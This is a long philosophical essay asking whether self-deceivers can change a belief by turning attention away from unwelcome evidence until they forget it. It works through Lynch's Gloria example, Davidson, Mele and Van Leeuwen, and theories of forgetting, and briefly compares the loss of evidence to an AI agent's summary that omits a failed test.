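# How Reasoners Lose Evidence Against Their Beliefs: Forgetting, Non-Access and Belief Change

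## What it means to lose evidence against a belief

Self-deception occurs, roughly, when a wish or an emotion leads someone to adopt or keep a false belief despite evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) shows that philosophers dispute almost everything beyond that description, including whether people ever deceive themselves on purpose. One popular idea is that people do it by turning their thoughts away from unwelcome evidence until it stops troubling them. Whether that could work is partly a psychological question about what happens to evidence that a person refuses to think about. The idea also raises an epistemological question about what a person may reasonably believe once the evidence is gone.

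Lynch (2014), in *Self-Deception and Shifts of Attention*, illustrates the idea with Gloria, who falls quickly for Tony. He is charming and generous and seems to have friends all over town. He works odd hours in his uncle's distribution business and says little about the job. Soon after the wedding, Gloria sees a newspaper headline linking the uncle with organised crime. She wonders whether Tony is in the Mob, and suddenly sees a connection between a string of odd incidents that Tony had explained separately. Horrified, she shuts the paper, pushes the article out of her mind and dwells on Tony's good qualities. For the time being, she can go on believing her husband is a good man.

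Let p be the welcome proposition that Tony is a decent man. C+ is the evidence for p (his generosity, his friends and the way he treats Gloria), and C− is the unwelcome evidence against p (the headline, the odd hours and the puzzling incidents). The headline names only the uncle, so most of the force of C− comes from things Gloria had known for months. If she forgot only the headline, she could still reach the same suspicion from the rest.

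Lynch allows C− to vary in strength. It may make a person justifiably believe that p is false (not-p), or only make her suspect it. He concentrates on the stronger kind of case. Strictly speaking, though, Gloria only asks herself a question, and that detail turns out to matter.

### Thinking of something and knowing it

Shutting the paper changes what Gloria is thinking about, but it may not change what she believes. Philosophers call a belief "occurrent" when a person is thinking of it and "dispositional" or "standing" when she holds it without thinking of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He rarely thinks about this but still believes it, much as a runner who can run a six-minute mile keeps that ability while she sleeps. On a common picture of the mind, Harry's memory stores a representation of the belief,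 and the belief becomes conscious when he retrieves that representation to reason or plan. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief* that some stored beliefs are easier to reach than others, and that different prompts bring up different ones.

The distinction poses a problem for anyone who hopes to change a belief by turning their attention elsewhere. Lynch quotes the philosopher David Kipp, who objected in 1980 that turning attention away from an unwelcome fact stops a person from thinking about it but not from knowing it. Gloria may spend an afternoon without thinking of the Mob, but she may also spend it without thinking of her own surname, and nobody would conclude that she no longer knows her surname.

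A better test is what happens when the question of Tony's character comes up again. Lynch assumes that someone who believes p will tend to think that p is true whenever she consciously considers whether it is. Suppose a friend asks Gloria what Tony does for a living. If she immediately recalls the headline and the odd incidents, she is in the same position as when she shut the paper. If she still doesn't recall them, she has in some sense forgotten them, though people can fail to recall something that is still in memory.

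According to evidentialism, a well-known theory of justification, whether a person is justified in believing something depends on the evidence she has. Perrine's *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (2018) examines several accounts of what it is to have evidence. Richard Feldman's is the strictest: people have only the evidence they are currently thinking of. On this view, Gloria loses C− as soon as she starts thinking about something else. Perrine finds this unacceptable, because people would then lose most of their knowledge whenever they fell into a dreamless sleep.

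Kevin McCain proposes that people have the evidence they are aware of, plus whatever they are disposed to bring to mind when they reflect on the question at issue. He rejects the other extreme, that everything a person has stored counts as their evidence. His example is Sara, a woman in her thirties with a buried memory that it rained on a particular day when she was three. She could recover it only through years of training and therapy, so it seems wrong to say she has that evidence now.

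This is sensible as far as it goes, but it has an awkward consequence for Gloria, because looking away is supposed to change her dispositions. If she trained herself to think only of Tony's kindness whenever his character came up, then on McCain's view she would no longer have C−, even if she could describe the headline to a detective. Perrine presses a similar point with a researcher who has published sound studies on a question but draws on his prejudices instead when he thinks about it. Surely the studies are still part of his evidence. Perrine also objects to the proposal that people have whatever evidence they are *able* to bring to mind by reflecting, since some people cannot reflect at will and still know plenty of things. There is no agreed account of what it takes to have evidence, so "Gloria has lost the evidence" can mean several things.

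### Two puzzles about deceiving oneself

Philosophers say that people deceive themselves in the strong sense when they make themselves acquire a belief that they knew, before trying, to be false or at least unwarranted. This definition is modeled on one person deceiving another. Gloria meets it only if, for a moment while reading the newspaper, she took p to be false or unwarranted and then talked herself back into believing it. If she only wondered about p, she kept her existing belief rather than acquiring one.

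C− separates self-deception from plain wishful thinking. A wishful thinker believes something because she wants it to be true, without much evidence for it. *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, by Baghramian and Nicholson, describes a self-deceiver as believing something despite evidence to the contrary. If Gloria had never come across anything suspicious, she would merely have been a trusting wife.

Modelling self-deception on deception between two people produces two puzzles, which Mele (1997) calls static and dynamic in *Real self-deception*. When a swindler sells a fake watch, the swindler believes that the watch is fake and the customer believes that it is genuine. The static puzzle is that a self-deceiver seems to need both beliefs at once, which looks like an impossible state of mind. The dynamic puzzle is how anyone could succeed in deceiving herself, since people who do something intentionally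 generally know what they are doing, and a customer who knew everything the swindler knew would not buy the watch.

The static puzzle is perhaps the less serious of the two. Baghramian and Nicholson note that saying someone both believes and does not believe p would be a contradiction. Believing both p and not-p is very odd, but we can say that someone does so without contradicting ourselves. It looks less odd if one of the beliefs is stored in memory and she seldom recalls it.

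The dynamic puzzle is harder, and one reply to it relies on forgetting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who has done something illegal. She destroys the records and fabricates diary entries and emails that suggest her innocence, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten, and her own forgeries lead her to believe sincerely that she was not involved. She never needs to hold contradictory beliefs, and she no longer knows about the trick by the time it has to work on her.

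The case looks coherent, but it is unusual. Much self-deception seems to happen on the spot, as with the philosopher who goes on thinking her article is excellent while she reads an accurate and damning rejection letter. The official also gets a great deal of help from the forged documents and a year of ordinary memory decay. Gloria has neither and can only think about something else.

### With a plan or without one

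Intentionalism, as Lynch defines it, is the view that people are ordinarily able to deceive themselves on purpose, without drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery. Intentionalists need not hold that all or even most self-deception is deliberate, although some do. Donald Davidson held that the self-deceiver must intend the deception. He observed that a man who chooses to read a newspaper and believes a false report in it has been deceived through something he did intentionally, but has not deceived himself. When intentionalists explain how people deceive themselves, they mostly cite shifts of attention like Gloria's, a theory called attentionalism.

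Mele thinks it is a mistake to compare self-deceivers with swindlers. Deceiving someone can simply mean causing him to believe something false, as Mele did when he told his son, in good faith, that some keys were on a desk. Self-deception usually requires only a false belief and a desire that biases how the person handles the evidence. Don, whose paper a journal has rejected, hopes that the referees were wrong and so misreads their sound criticisms as misunderstandings. Sid is in love with Roz and takes her refusals to date him as a sign that she is playing hard to get. Ann has evidence that her husband is having an affair, but she may decide that he loves her too much for it to be worth thinking about, or her attention may drift because the subject is unpleasant. None of these people first believes the truth and then tries to stop believing it.

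A 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, on which Mele relies, supports the claim that motives can work this way. Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced of the link than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the gap was much smaller, and heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the article described the danger as modest, the heavy-consuming women were no harder to convince than the others. The threatened women may have read the article more critically or less carefully. Neither explanation requires that they planned to deceive themselves.

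Kunda, however, measured how far the evidence initially persuaded people, and nobody in the study had to lose a memory. The two theories of Gloria differ on this point. On the attentional account, she grasps the force of C− and then has to get rid of it. If Mele is right about the ordinary cases, the unwelcome evidence often never gets its full weight, so there is much less to get rid of.

Mele gives four conditions that are together sufficient for someone to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief: the belief is false, her motives bias how she treats the relevant data, this biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and the data she has at the time support the opposite belief better. If Gloria really did lose C−, her remaining data would favour p, and she would no longer meet the last condition. Mele can accept this, since he does not think the condition is necessary. Still,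 it is a little strange that a self-deceiver would count less clearly as one the more completely she succeeded.

In reply, the intentionalist philosopher José Bermúdez asks why strong desires so often fail to bias belief, if a desire is all it takes. Many people badly want to be rich without coming to believe that they are. Mele answers that bias depends on how bad a person would find each possible mistake. This helps, though it hardly predicts who will deceive herself and when. Other critics point to behaviour that seems to show that the person knows the truth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student called Ellen insists that she is doing well in biology, yet avoids looking at her marks and feels a flash of dread at an email from her teacher. Mele would say that a suspicion is enough to explain the dread. That seems right, since Gloria could be frightened of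 a newspaper even if she only suspected that her husband was a gangster.

A middle position may describe Gloria best. In *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, Lynch (2017) argues that self-deceivers are deceived because of their own intentional actions, but that they do not act with the intention of deceiving themselves. Gloria shuts the paper on purpose, but she may do so only to stop feeling sick.

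Both camps claim that common usage is on their side. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024), in *Self-Deception*, tested this with 160 adults, who read short stories and rated from 0 to 100 how far each was a case of self-deception. Stories in which the character meant to deceive herself scored only about 6 points higher than stories in which she did not, while whether she ended up with the false belief made a difference of about 14 points. So ordinary speakers do not seem to require an intention to deceive oneself. The result needs some caution, because participants tended to read an intention into the stories even where the text ruled one out. They also applied the term generously, giving a score of 58 to a story with no intention, no prior knowledge of the truth and no resulting false belief. In any case, how people use the term cannot settle how self-deception happens.

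### What follows from a shut newspaper

Suppose Gloria continues for months to turn her mind to something pleasant whenever she starts to remember the article. Whether this can make her forget C− is a question for experiments, and psychologists have run many on what happens to thoughts and memories that people try to avoid.

A belief can survive the loss of the evidence that supported it. People hold many opinions that they can no longer give reasons for. Gloria might forget the headline entirely and still distrust Tony, without being able to explain why.

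Suppose Gloria's belief does change, so that she sincerely thinks Tony is a decent man and can recall no evidence against it. Is she being reasonable? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidentialism* describes a similar case. Fifteen years ago, a man heard from a reliable source that a certain newscaster nearly always gets the news wrong. He still has this information in memory but cannot recall it, and he now trusts the newscaster because newscasters are generally reliable. His trust is justified if only evidence he can recall counts, but unjustified if stored evidence also counts, even though he could reflect all day without finding anything wrong with it. Gloria's position is worse in one respect, because she made the evidence inaccessible herself.

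Versions of these questions arise for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task in many steps. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long tasks an agent often replaces its older records with a shorter summary, a practice called compaction. Suppose an agent's log contains a failed software test, but the summary includes only the tests that passed. The omission need not have come from any wish, so the puzzles about self-deception may never arise. We can still ask whether the record of the failure is gone or merely out of view, whether the agent will now treat the software as sound, and whether it would be reasonable to rely on that verdict. Whether the agent *believes* anything is a separate question. Mandelbaum and Ballarini think that language models might qualify as believers on more theories of belief than philosophers used to suppose, if the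 models' internal representations prove complex enough.

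## The theory that people deceive themselves by looking away

The name "attentionalism" comes from the term "attentional accounts" of self-deception, which Lockie (2003) used in *Depth psychology and self-deception*. The theory concerns attention to thoughts as well as to things. Gloria could throw out every newspaper in the house, but this would not help her deceive herself as long as she remembered what she had read and what it meant.

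Lynch complains, fairly, that philosophers mostly state this view in passing. He quotes six of them to show how common it is. The six agree that looking away matters but disagree about what state of mind it leaves a person in.

### What six philosophers think happens

Hamlyn's version, from 1971, is perhaps the simplest. He thinks someone who repeatedly puts something out of his mind may eventually forget it. Gloria would then have only C+ left, and would presumably conclude that Tony is a decent man.

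In a passage from 1976 that Lynch quotes, Audi says that the process often begins with "consciously putting the evidence against p out of mind" and attending eagerly to any evidence for p. The unwelcome belief then becomes inaccessible. Whisner likewise thinks that people can lose a warranted belief by refusing to focus on what supports it. But both hold that, in the more common case, the person loses the unwelcome belief without gaining the welcome one. Gloria would stop believing that Tony is a gangster but would not come to believe that he isn't one. One might object that this is not deception, since she has not ended up with a mistaken belief.

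Audi has an answer of sorts. Van Leeuwen (2008), in *Finite Rational Self-Deceivers*, lists him among the philosophers who think that self-deceivers merely *avow* p, meaning that they say it without the deep connections to action that a real belief has. Van Leeuwen disagrees, and gives the example of a gambler who goes to the casino having deceived himself that he can win his way out of debt. The gambler stakes money on the idea, which seems enough to count as believing it.

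Perring insists most strongly that people do this on purpose. In a reply to Mele, he describes Sam, who has been through two bitter divorces and whose religious convictions would not let him stay with an unfaithful wife. A close friend reports seeing Sam's wife, Sally, with another man. Sam shudders, tells himself not to think about it, turns on the television and drinks a few beers. He does not think about the evidence again for several weeks. Sam does not hide his intention, even from himself. For now, he cares more about staying calm than about finding out the truth. Perring describes him as *maintaining* a belief, whereas the man in Hamlyn's example has to lose one.

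The other two philosophers fit the theory less well. In *Incoherence and Irrationality* and its companion essay *Deception and Division* (1986), Davidson defends the idea that self-deceivers are irrational by their own standards. His example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has said discouraging things, but who knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm. Carlos realises that the evidence as a whole points to failure. The thought of failing is painful, which gives him a motive to make himself believe he will pass, and he may do this by pushing the bad evidence into the background. This much is attentionalism, but Davidson adds that the self-deceiver "cannot afford to forget" where the evidence points. Carlos must remain aware that it favours failure, because that awareness drives his efforts.

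In Van Leeuwen's account, the self-deceiver also keeps the evidence. He describes a woman whose boyfriend abuses her and who has every reason to expect more abuse. Thinking about the past abuse stings, because she badly wants it to stop, while thinking about his promises to change makes her feel better. Like everyone else, she tends to avoid discomfort, so her attention drifts towards the promises, and she comes to believe, without planning to, that the abuse will end. Suppressing some memories is only one of several things that help this happen. Van Leeuwen defines self-deception as holding a belief, because of a related desire, that conflicts with what one's own standards and the evidence one *has* would usually dictate, so the woman would no longer fit the definition if she lost all her evidence of abuse.

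Van Leeuwen does recognise a deliberate form of self-deception, in which a person wants to have the belief itself. For example, a footballer might want to believe that her coach won't be angry, because the belief would make her less nervous and help her play better. He says she might deliberately use suppression to undermine her memory of the contrary evidence. Lynch quotes this remark, which makes Van Leeuwen an attentionalist about deliberate cases but does not represent his account of the most common ones.

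### Flight, fight and falling asleep

Lynch offers a conjecture about why someone who believes in deliberate self-deception would favour this strategy over others. It is based on a distinction between two ways of treating C−. In a flight response, the person turns away from the evidence and tries to suppress what she knows, as Gloria does when she shuts the paper. In a fight response, she faces the evidence and tries to explain it away, as Gloria would if she told herself that the reporter must have a grudge against Tony's uncle.

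Fighting raises the dynamic puzzle again. Suppose the story about the grudge is a bad reason to doubt the headline, since Gloria would not be deceiving herself by citing a good one. Either she thinks the story casts real doubt on the headline or she knows it doesn't. If she thinks it does, she is making an honest mistake, and it is unclear why anyone should call this an attempt at deception. If she knows it doesn't, she is attempting deception but won't be fooled.

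Lynch (2009), in *Prospects for an Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, finds the same difficulty in lying to oneself, distorting the evidence and gathering it selectively. In each case he relies on what he calls the knowledge condition, that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it. The condition has some intuitive support. If a man bids for a painting without knowing that it is a forgery, he intentionally bids for a painting, but he does not intentionally bid for a forgery. Lynch also cites a 1997 study in which Malle and Knobe gave stories to 225 undergraduates, who were generally unwilling to call an action intentional if the agent did not know she was performing it.

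But the condition is controversial. José Bermúdez objects that a man may work to earn a wage and lose touch with that intention while working. Lynch replies that the man still knows why he is working, since he could tell you at once if you asked. (This is Kipp's distinction between thinking of something and knowing it, used here for a different purpose.) William Talbott, in another reply to Mele, rejects the condition altogether. He holds that an action is intentional if it depends on the agent's beliefs and desires in a way that responds to evidence and reasoning, and that none of this has to be conscious. If Talbott is right, people might rationalise intentionally without realising it, and attentionalism would lose one of its main attractions.

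If we grant the condition, though, flight does look better than fight. Gloria's plan can work even if she knows that she is turning on the television to stop thinking about the Mob. Like sleep, forgetting may result from her actions but is not itself an action. To fall asleep, a person lies down in a dark, quiet room, closes her eyes and waits. She intends to fall asleep, but falling asleep is not a further thing she does, and she isn't aware of it when it happens.

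The comparison also answers a subtler objection. If Gloria is intentionally not thinking about the Mob, then by the knowledge condition she knows that she is not thinking about it, which seems to require thinking about it. Lynch answers that she is intentionally doing something else, such as watching television. The psychologist Daniel Wegner reports that people who want to stop thinking about something usually distract themselves. If the distraction works, Gloria stops thinking about the Mob without having to monitor whether she has stopped.

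This seems right about the moment when the thought goes. It is less clear what happens afterwards, since a sleeper does not have to keep herself asleep, whereas Gloria will keep coming across things that remind her of C−. Lockie objects to the account using a case of this sort. Joe has sex with men and thinks of himself as straight. When he remembers one of these encounters, his attention quickly moves to his wedding, or to how macho his army friends think he is. Something in Joe must be steering his attention, and it must recognise which memories count as evidence that he is gay. Psychological theories of attention do not allow for anything this sophisticated. According to them, people select what to attend to because they cannot process everything, and whatever does the selecting responds only to simple signals such as a loud bang or one's own name. Lockie concludes that the attentional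 account either needs a part of the mind that sees all the evidence and hides some of it from the rest, as in psychoanalysis, or uses "attention" as little more than a metaphor. He is happy with the psychoanalytic option, but most attentionalists would not be.

The objection is weak for Gloria's first evening, when she consciously recognises the evidence and consciously turns away from it. It becomes serious if she has to keep doing this for months without noticing what she is avoiding. If she really forgot C−, she would have nothing left to avoid. So attentionalists have reason to hope that looking away leads to forgetting, because they could then avoid both the dynamic puzzle and Lockie's divided mind.

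### Why she would have to forget

Kipp (1980) argues in *On Self-Deception* that looking away from a fact does not stop a person from knowing it. According to Lynch, Kipp foresaw the obvious reply, that the person will eventually forget the fact, and found it psychologically unrealistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among the minority of philosophers who doubt that self-deception is possible.

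An attentionalist might try to meet Kipp in some other way, without bringing in forgetting at all. Lynch argues that this cannot be done. We can set out his argument as follows:

1. The self-deceiver wants to think that p whenever she considers whether p is true.
2. C− is relevant whenever she considers whether p is true.
3. She took C− to be compelling evidence against p, so she will not think that p if C− comes to mind.
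4. So C− must stay out of her mind on occasions when it is relevant.
5. If something she knew does not come to mind when it is relevant, she has forgotten it.
6. So her strategy will work only if she forgets C−.

The argument also applies to Audi and Whisner. Someone who only wants to stop thinking that Tony is a gangster, and doesn't care whether she comes to think well of him, still needs C− not to come to mind when the question arises.

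Premise 2 is hard to deny, since a link to organised crime surely bears on whether Tony is a decent man. Premise 5 is Lynch's criterion of forgetting, and it seems a little too broad when applied to a single occasion. If somebody at a birthday party toasts Tony as "a good man" and Gloria drinks to it without going over the evidence, it would be odd to say that she had forgotten the headline just because it didn't occur to her then. But the argument depends only on the times when she seriously asks herself what sort of man she married.

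Premise 3 is harder to assess because it depends on how strong C− is. If Gloria had concluded that Tony was in the Mob, a glimpse of the headline would probably bring the conclusion back. But in the story she only wonders whether he is. A person can remember why she was suspicious and still think that p is more likely than not. Lynch says his argument applies equally to belief and suspicion, since in either case the person would have to suppress what she knows. That is correct if Gloria wants never to feel the suspicion again, but if she only wants to keep believing that Tony is decent, she may be able to do so with the headline in plain view.

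How much she has to forget is also open to some debate. Davidson once walked into his neighbour's house in Princeton, thinking it was his own. He was not surprised to find the neighbour's wife there, and thought it kind of her to offer him a drink. He noticed that somebody had rearranged the furniture, then that much of it was new, and finally that the room was a mirror image of the one he knew, which made him realise his mistake. Until then, he had plenty of evidence that he was in the wrong house, but he didn't see it as such because he had an explanation for each oddity.

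Before she saw the headline, Gloria was in much the same position, with a separate explanation from Tony for each puzzling incident. If she could get back to that state, she could remember every incident and still believe in him. She would have to forget the headline and the insight it prompted, that the incidents fit together. Losing an insight is still a kind of forgetting, so Lynch's conclusion stands. But it is a much smaller loss than he seems to have in mind, and someone who tested Gloria's memory of the incidents might find nothing missing.

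### Could she leave the question alone?

Premise 1 assumes that the self-deceiver wants to have a pleasant answer ready when the question arises. Sam seems to want the question not to arise at all. Lynch responds to this in a footnote, saying that a person who only wants to avoid the issue is not trying to deceive herself in the strong sense. Others would object to this restriction. Mike Martin, also replying to Mele, thinks that much ordinary self-deception consists in evading painful topics and unpleasant truths, and that a mere suspicion or fear is enough to set it off.

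This dispute is partly about a word, so it is more useful to ask what Sam believes during those weeks in front of the television. If he would conclude, on considering the matter, that Sally was having an affair, then by Lynch's test of belief he believes it the whole time, and drinking beer has only spared him the pain of thinking about it. If he would still think her faithful, because he refused to follow the thought to its conclusion on the night his friend told him, then he never lost his old belief and had no need to get it back. In either case, Sam has not removed an unwelcome belief by looking away from the evidence for it.

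Perring's second example is Andrew, who is eight. When his brother starts telling him that his pet rabbit has died, Andrew puts his hands over his ears, yells and runs from the room. Perring says that Sam and Andrew both "find ways to forget" what they have been told. For Andrew, at least, this seems wrong. If he didn't take in the news, he had nothing to forget, and if he did, running out of the room doesn't explain how he forgot it.

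Avoidance also depends on circumstances. Perring admits that Sam stays deceived partly because he is lucky enough not to encounter the evidence again. Gloria is married to Tony, so she will keep seeing his odd hours and the respect his friends all over town show him. She might change the subject for an evening or a week, but a strategy that works only while nobody raises the question doesn't give her what she wants.

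### Could the evidence come to weigh less?

A more promising reply is that Gloria need not get rid of C− if she can make it matter less. If she dwells on Tony's good qualities and neglects the rest, she may gradually come to see C+ as the stronger evidence. C− could then come to mind without undermining her belief, and premise 3 would be false.

Lynch considers this possibility and rejects it. He compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If you have measured the lines and found that they match, staring at them and neglecting the memory of measuring them will not make their appearance any more persuasive. You might be fooled again if you *forgot* that you had measured them.

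He also borrows Mele's example of Sid, who takes Roz's refusals as flirtation. If Sid understood the refusals correctly at first, it is hard to see how ignoring them could change what he thinks they mean. To see them as flirtation, he has to reinterpret them, which requires thinking about them and is therefore a fight response.

The example of Sid is persuasive, with one qualification. Lynch says that a person can't fight and flee unwelcome evidence at the same time, just as she couldn't do both with a menacing animal. This is true at any one moment, but Sid has weeks, so he might explain the refusals away on Monday and avoid thinking about them from Tuesday onwards. But this doesn't help the intentionalist much, because the deception would depend mainly on Monday's explanation, and we have already seen how hard it is to fool oneself with an explanation one knows to be bogus. If Sid reinterprets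 the refusals without meaning to deceive himself, his case is the kind that Mele describes.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a less apt comparison. Measuring the lines settles whether they are equal in length, and shows that their appearance is misleading and should count for nothing. C− does not cancel C+ in this way. Tony is generous whether or not he is a gangster, and Gloria has to judge how much his generosity reveals about him, with no measurement to settle it. If attention ever changes how much weight people give to evidence, one would expect it to do so in loose judgements like Gloria's, so a case with a decisive measurement is a poor place to look for the effect.

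There is some evidence that what people attend to affects what they believe. Mele, drawing on a survey of research by Nisbett and Ross, reports that vivid information tends to have a disproportionate influence on people's beliefs, and that drawing their attention to one possible cause of an event significantly affects their judgement of what caused it. A desire that p can make the evidence for p more vivid. This is a problem for Lynch, but a smaller one than it first appears, because Mele explains the influence of vivid information partly by the fact that people recall it more easily. To that extent, duller evidence has less influence because it doesn't come to mind, which counts as forgetting by Lynch's criterion.

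Studies of repetition provide more direct evidence of a change in how people assess a claim. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. This happens even with some statements that contradict what people already know. So Lynch's claim that merely attending more or less to something leaves one's attitude to it unchanged is too simple.

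Repeating that Tony is generous would not help Gloria, because she is already sure of that and needs his generosity to count for more. She would do better to repeat p itself, that Tony is a decent man, since repetition might make p seem truer whatever the evidence. But experiments on the effect mostly use trivia, and the shifts in ratings are typically modest. They do little to show that someone with strong evidence that her husband is a criminal could talk herself out of believing it by repetition. And if the thought of the Mob keeps coming back uninvited, she will be repeating that too.

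My guess would be that repetition and selective attention can tip a belief when the evidence is fairly evenly balanced.

 They seem much less likely to overturn one when C− is compelling, which is the case that Lynch has in mind.

Van Leeuwen's account of the abused woman raises the same issue. If the past abuse doesn't come to mind when she asks herself whether the abuse will stop, she has forgotten it by Lynch's criterion, although Van Leeuwen would say that she still has the evidence. If it does come to mind, something must explain why a few promises outweigh it. Van Leeuwen mentions that established beliefs are slow to change, and that people can be more sceptical of some claims than of others. The woman, for example, is more suspicious than usual of her friends' warnings. This explanation is believable, but it involves more than looking away, and she does none of it with the aim of deceiving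 herself. Lynch's argument therefore does little to undermine it.

### Davidson's divided mind

Davidson seems to explain how the self-deceiver can keep C− and still believe p. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004), first published in 1982, he distinguishes accepting a contradiction, which nobody can knowingly do, from accepting each of two contradictory propositions separately, which people can do if they hold the two apart. He thinks that making sense of this requires us to regard the mind as containing several partly independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a relatively modest division. But David Pears treats the deceiving part of the mind as a separate centre of agency.

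Lynch is unconvinced by Davidson's talk of partitions. Davidson admitted that it was metaphorical, and Lynch thinks it can literally mean only one of two things. Either C− is not in the person's mind at the moment, in which case Kipp's objection applies, or she has forgotten it.

This overlooks that, on Davidson's account, Carlos ordinarily walls off a principle of reasoning, and his memory of the two failed tests can stay where it is. The principle is the "requirement of total evidence", under which thinkers must believe the hypothesis best supported by all their available relevant evidence. Davidson holds that all thinkers accept it, at least in practice. He sees no obvious reason why either side of the wall should be closed to consciousness. The unwelcome belief has to go behind the wall too only in the extreme case, where a belief that p is false directly motivates the belief that p is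 true.

A third possibility is that Carlos remembers his failures and knows what they indicate, but does not take them into account when he forms his opinion about the next test. Premise 3 would then be false, because C− could come to mind without stopping him from thinking that p.

This is a problem for attentionalists because it describes a state of mind without explaining how anyone could get into it by looking away. Davidson says that a desire causes the requirement to lapse but is no reason for it to lapse, which is why the result is irrational. He declines to say in detail how people keep the conflicting beliefs apart. He writes that the boundaries are "conceptual aids to the coherent description of genuine irrationalities", and that nobody discovers them by introspection. He also says that the agent cannot survey his whole mind without erasing them. So if Carlos considered all his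 evidence together, his happy belief would be at risk. He and Gloria would both have to avoid doing that, and Gloria cannot count on avoiding it for the rest of her marriage.

Critics have doubted whether the division makes sense even as a description. John Heil argued that it is implausible once we spell out the metaphor, and that we can explain irrationality without it. Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, defends Davidson against both charges. *Davidson on rationality and irrationality* (1999) contends that the division is inconsistent with Davidson's own holism, roughly the view that each belief is the belief it is because of its connections to many others. For example, Carlos's belief that he will pass and his belief that he will fail are both about driving tests, examiners and licences. Davidson grants that each must belong to the same vast network of beliefs about such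 things, so it is hard to say where the division between them would be.

Davidson discussed Pears's suggestion that the self-deceiver must forget, or otherwise conceal from herself, how she came to hold her belief. He agreed that someone who managed this would clearly have succeeded in deceiving herself, and would end up in "a pleasantly consistent frame of mind". He was more interested in people who have not managed it, and who need continuing motivation to hold the happy thought in place because reality or memory keeps threatening it. Carlos has to keep up the effort for as long as he remembers his failed tests, and Gloria could stop trying only if she forgot.

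## Forgetting, retrieval failure and not having something in mind

If Gloria can relax only once she has forgotten C−, it matters what counts as forgetting. People say they forgot when they miss a phone call at noon, when a schoolfriend's name doesn't come back to them until bedtime, and when they can't recall whole years of early childhood. Some of these kinds of forgetting would help Gloria much more than others.

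Lynch gives the example of Smith, who has learned of a shortcut from A to B. If Smith doesn't think about the shortcut for years, he hasn't necessarily forgotten it, since he may have had no reason to go from A to B. But if he then makes the journey, doesn't think of the shortcut and goes the long way, we can say that he forgot it. We can say the same if somebody asks him whether he knows a shortcut and nothing comes to mind. For Lynch, forgetting depends on whether the information comes to mind when it is relevant.

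The idle years are a case of non-access. Smith isn't thinking of the shortcut, but it is in his memory and would occur to him if he needed it. When he takes the long road, the cause is either retrieval failure or erasure. In retrieval failure, the shortcut is still in his memory, and a better cue, more time or a stronger incentive could bring it back. In erasure, no trace of it remains. Smith takes the long road in both cases and may not notice any difference between them.

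Lynch mentions this difference only in a footnote, where he allows that a self-deceiver who had forgotten C− without erasing it might eventually recall it. His argument doesn't depend on the difference, because either failure would keep C− out of Gloria's mind when she thinks about Tony. But the difference greatly affects how long she would stay deceived.

### Three awkward cases

Lynch's criterion fits Smith's case better than some others. In *Forgetting*, Frise imagines a trivia player who is asked to name the fifth president of the United States. The player can rule out James Madison and can tell that the right name sounds like his, but can't produce "James Monroe". The name is relevant and does not come to mind, so by Lynch's criterion the player has forgotten it. Frise agrees, but thinks the player still knows it.

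Koriat (1995) notes that people who cannot find a name are sometimes convinced that they know it and would recall it with enough time and effort. Schacter (2022) classifies such cases as "blocking", in which information in memory is temporarily inaccessible even though the person has strong cues for it.

If people can forget something while still knowing it, the attentionalists' appeal to forgetting is a weaker reply to Kipp than it looked. He could agree that Gloria has forgotten the headline but say that she still knows about it. This doesn't affect Lynch's argument, which is about what comes to mind when Gloria considers p. But if she had the Mob on the tip of her tongue, she would hardly be at peace, because she would know that there was *something* about Tony.

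Distraction raises a different problem. Suppose Smith takes the long road because he is arguing with his sister on the phone. He might well say afterwards that he forgot to take the shortcut. But it would be odd to say that he had forgotten the shortcut itself, since he could have described it to his sister if she had asked. Schacter calls this sort of lapse absent-mindedness, and one form of it is a failure to start retrieving. As with the birthday toast to Tony, Lynch's criterion counts too much as forgetting, unless we add that the person must be considering the question the information is relevant to.

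People can also remember information too late. Suppose a witness can't tell the police what colour a car was, but remembers an hour later. We would naturally say that she forgot the colour during the interview and remembered it afterwards. This is consistent as long as we treat forgetting as something that is true of a person at a particular time.

Such recoveries are common even in the laboratory. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Endel Tulving, in which people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times in a row. They produced only about half of the words on all three tests. One failure to recall something is therefore poor evidence that the failure will last, and Gloria needs it to last. If she doesn't recall C− on Tuesday but does on Wednesday, she benefits only on Tuesday.

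### Does a temporary lapse count?

Michaelian (2010), in *The Epistemology of Forgetting*, counts failure to retrieve a stored record as a kind of forgetting. He reserves "forgetting" for losses from long-term memory, so a person cannot forget something that never entered it. He distinguishes two kinds of loss. A record is unavailable if memory no longer contains it, and inaccessible if memory contains it but the person cannot now retrieve it in response to relevant things around her. Michaelian thinks that most forgetting is due to inaccessibility and may be temporary.

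Frise objects that people sometimes forget things that are perfectly accessible. If something stops a traveller on the way to a town, it doesn't follow that all the roads to the town are blocked. He imagines deciding to phone someone at noon and then being so preoccupied at noon that the call never occurs to him. He has forgotten to call, although an alarm would have been enough to remind him. To cover such cases, Frise proposes that a person forgets something to a certain extent, at a certain time, if and only if:

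1. she has learned it by that time;
2. she fails, to that extent, to access it internally at that time; and
3. either she intends to access it by then, or it is internally inaccessible to her to that extent.

The word "internally" is needed for cases like that of a person who cannot remember what she was doing a year ago and watches a video of herself doing it. She now has the information, but she still doesn't remember. Without the third condition, the theory would imply that we are constantly forgetting nearly everything we know. A person who isn't thinking of her locker combination, and has no plan to think of it, has not forgotten it if she could recall it easily.

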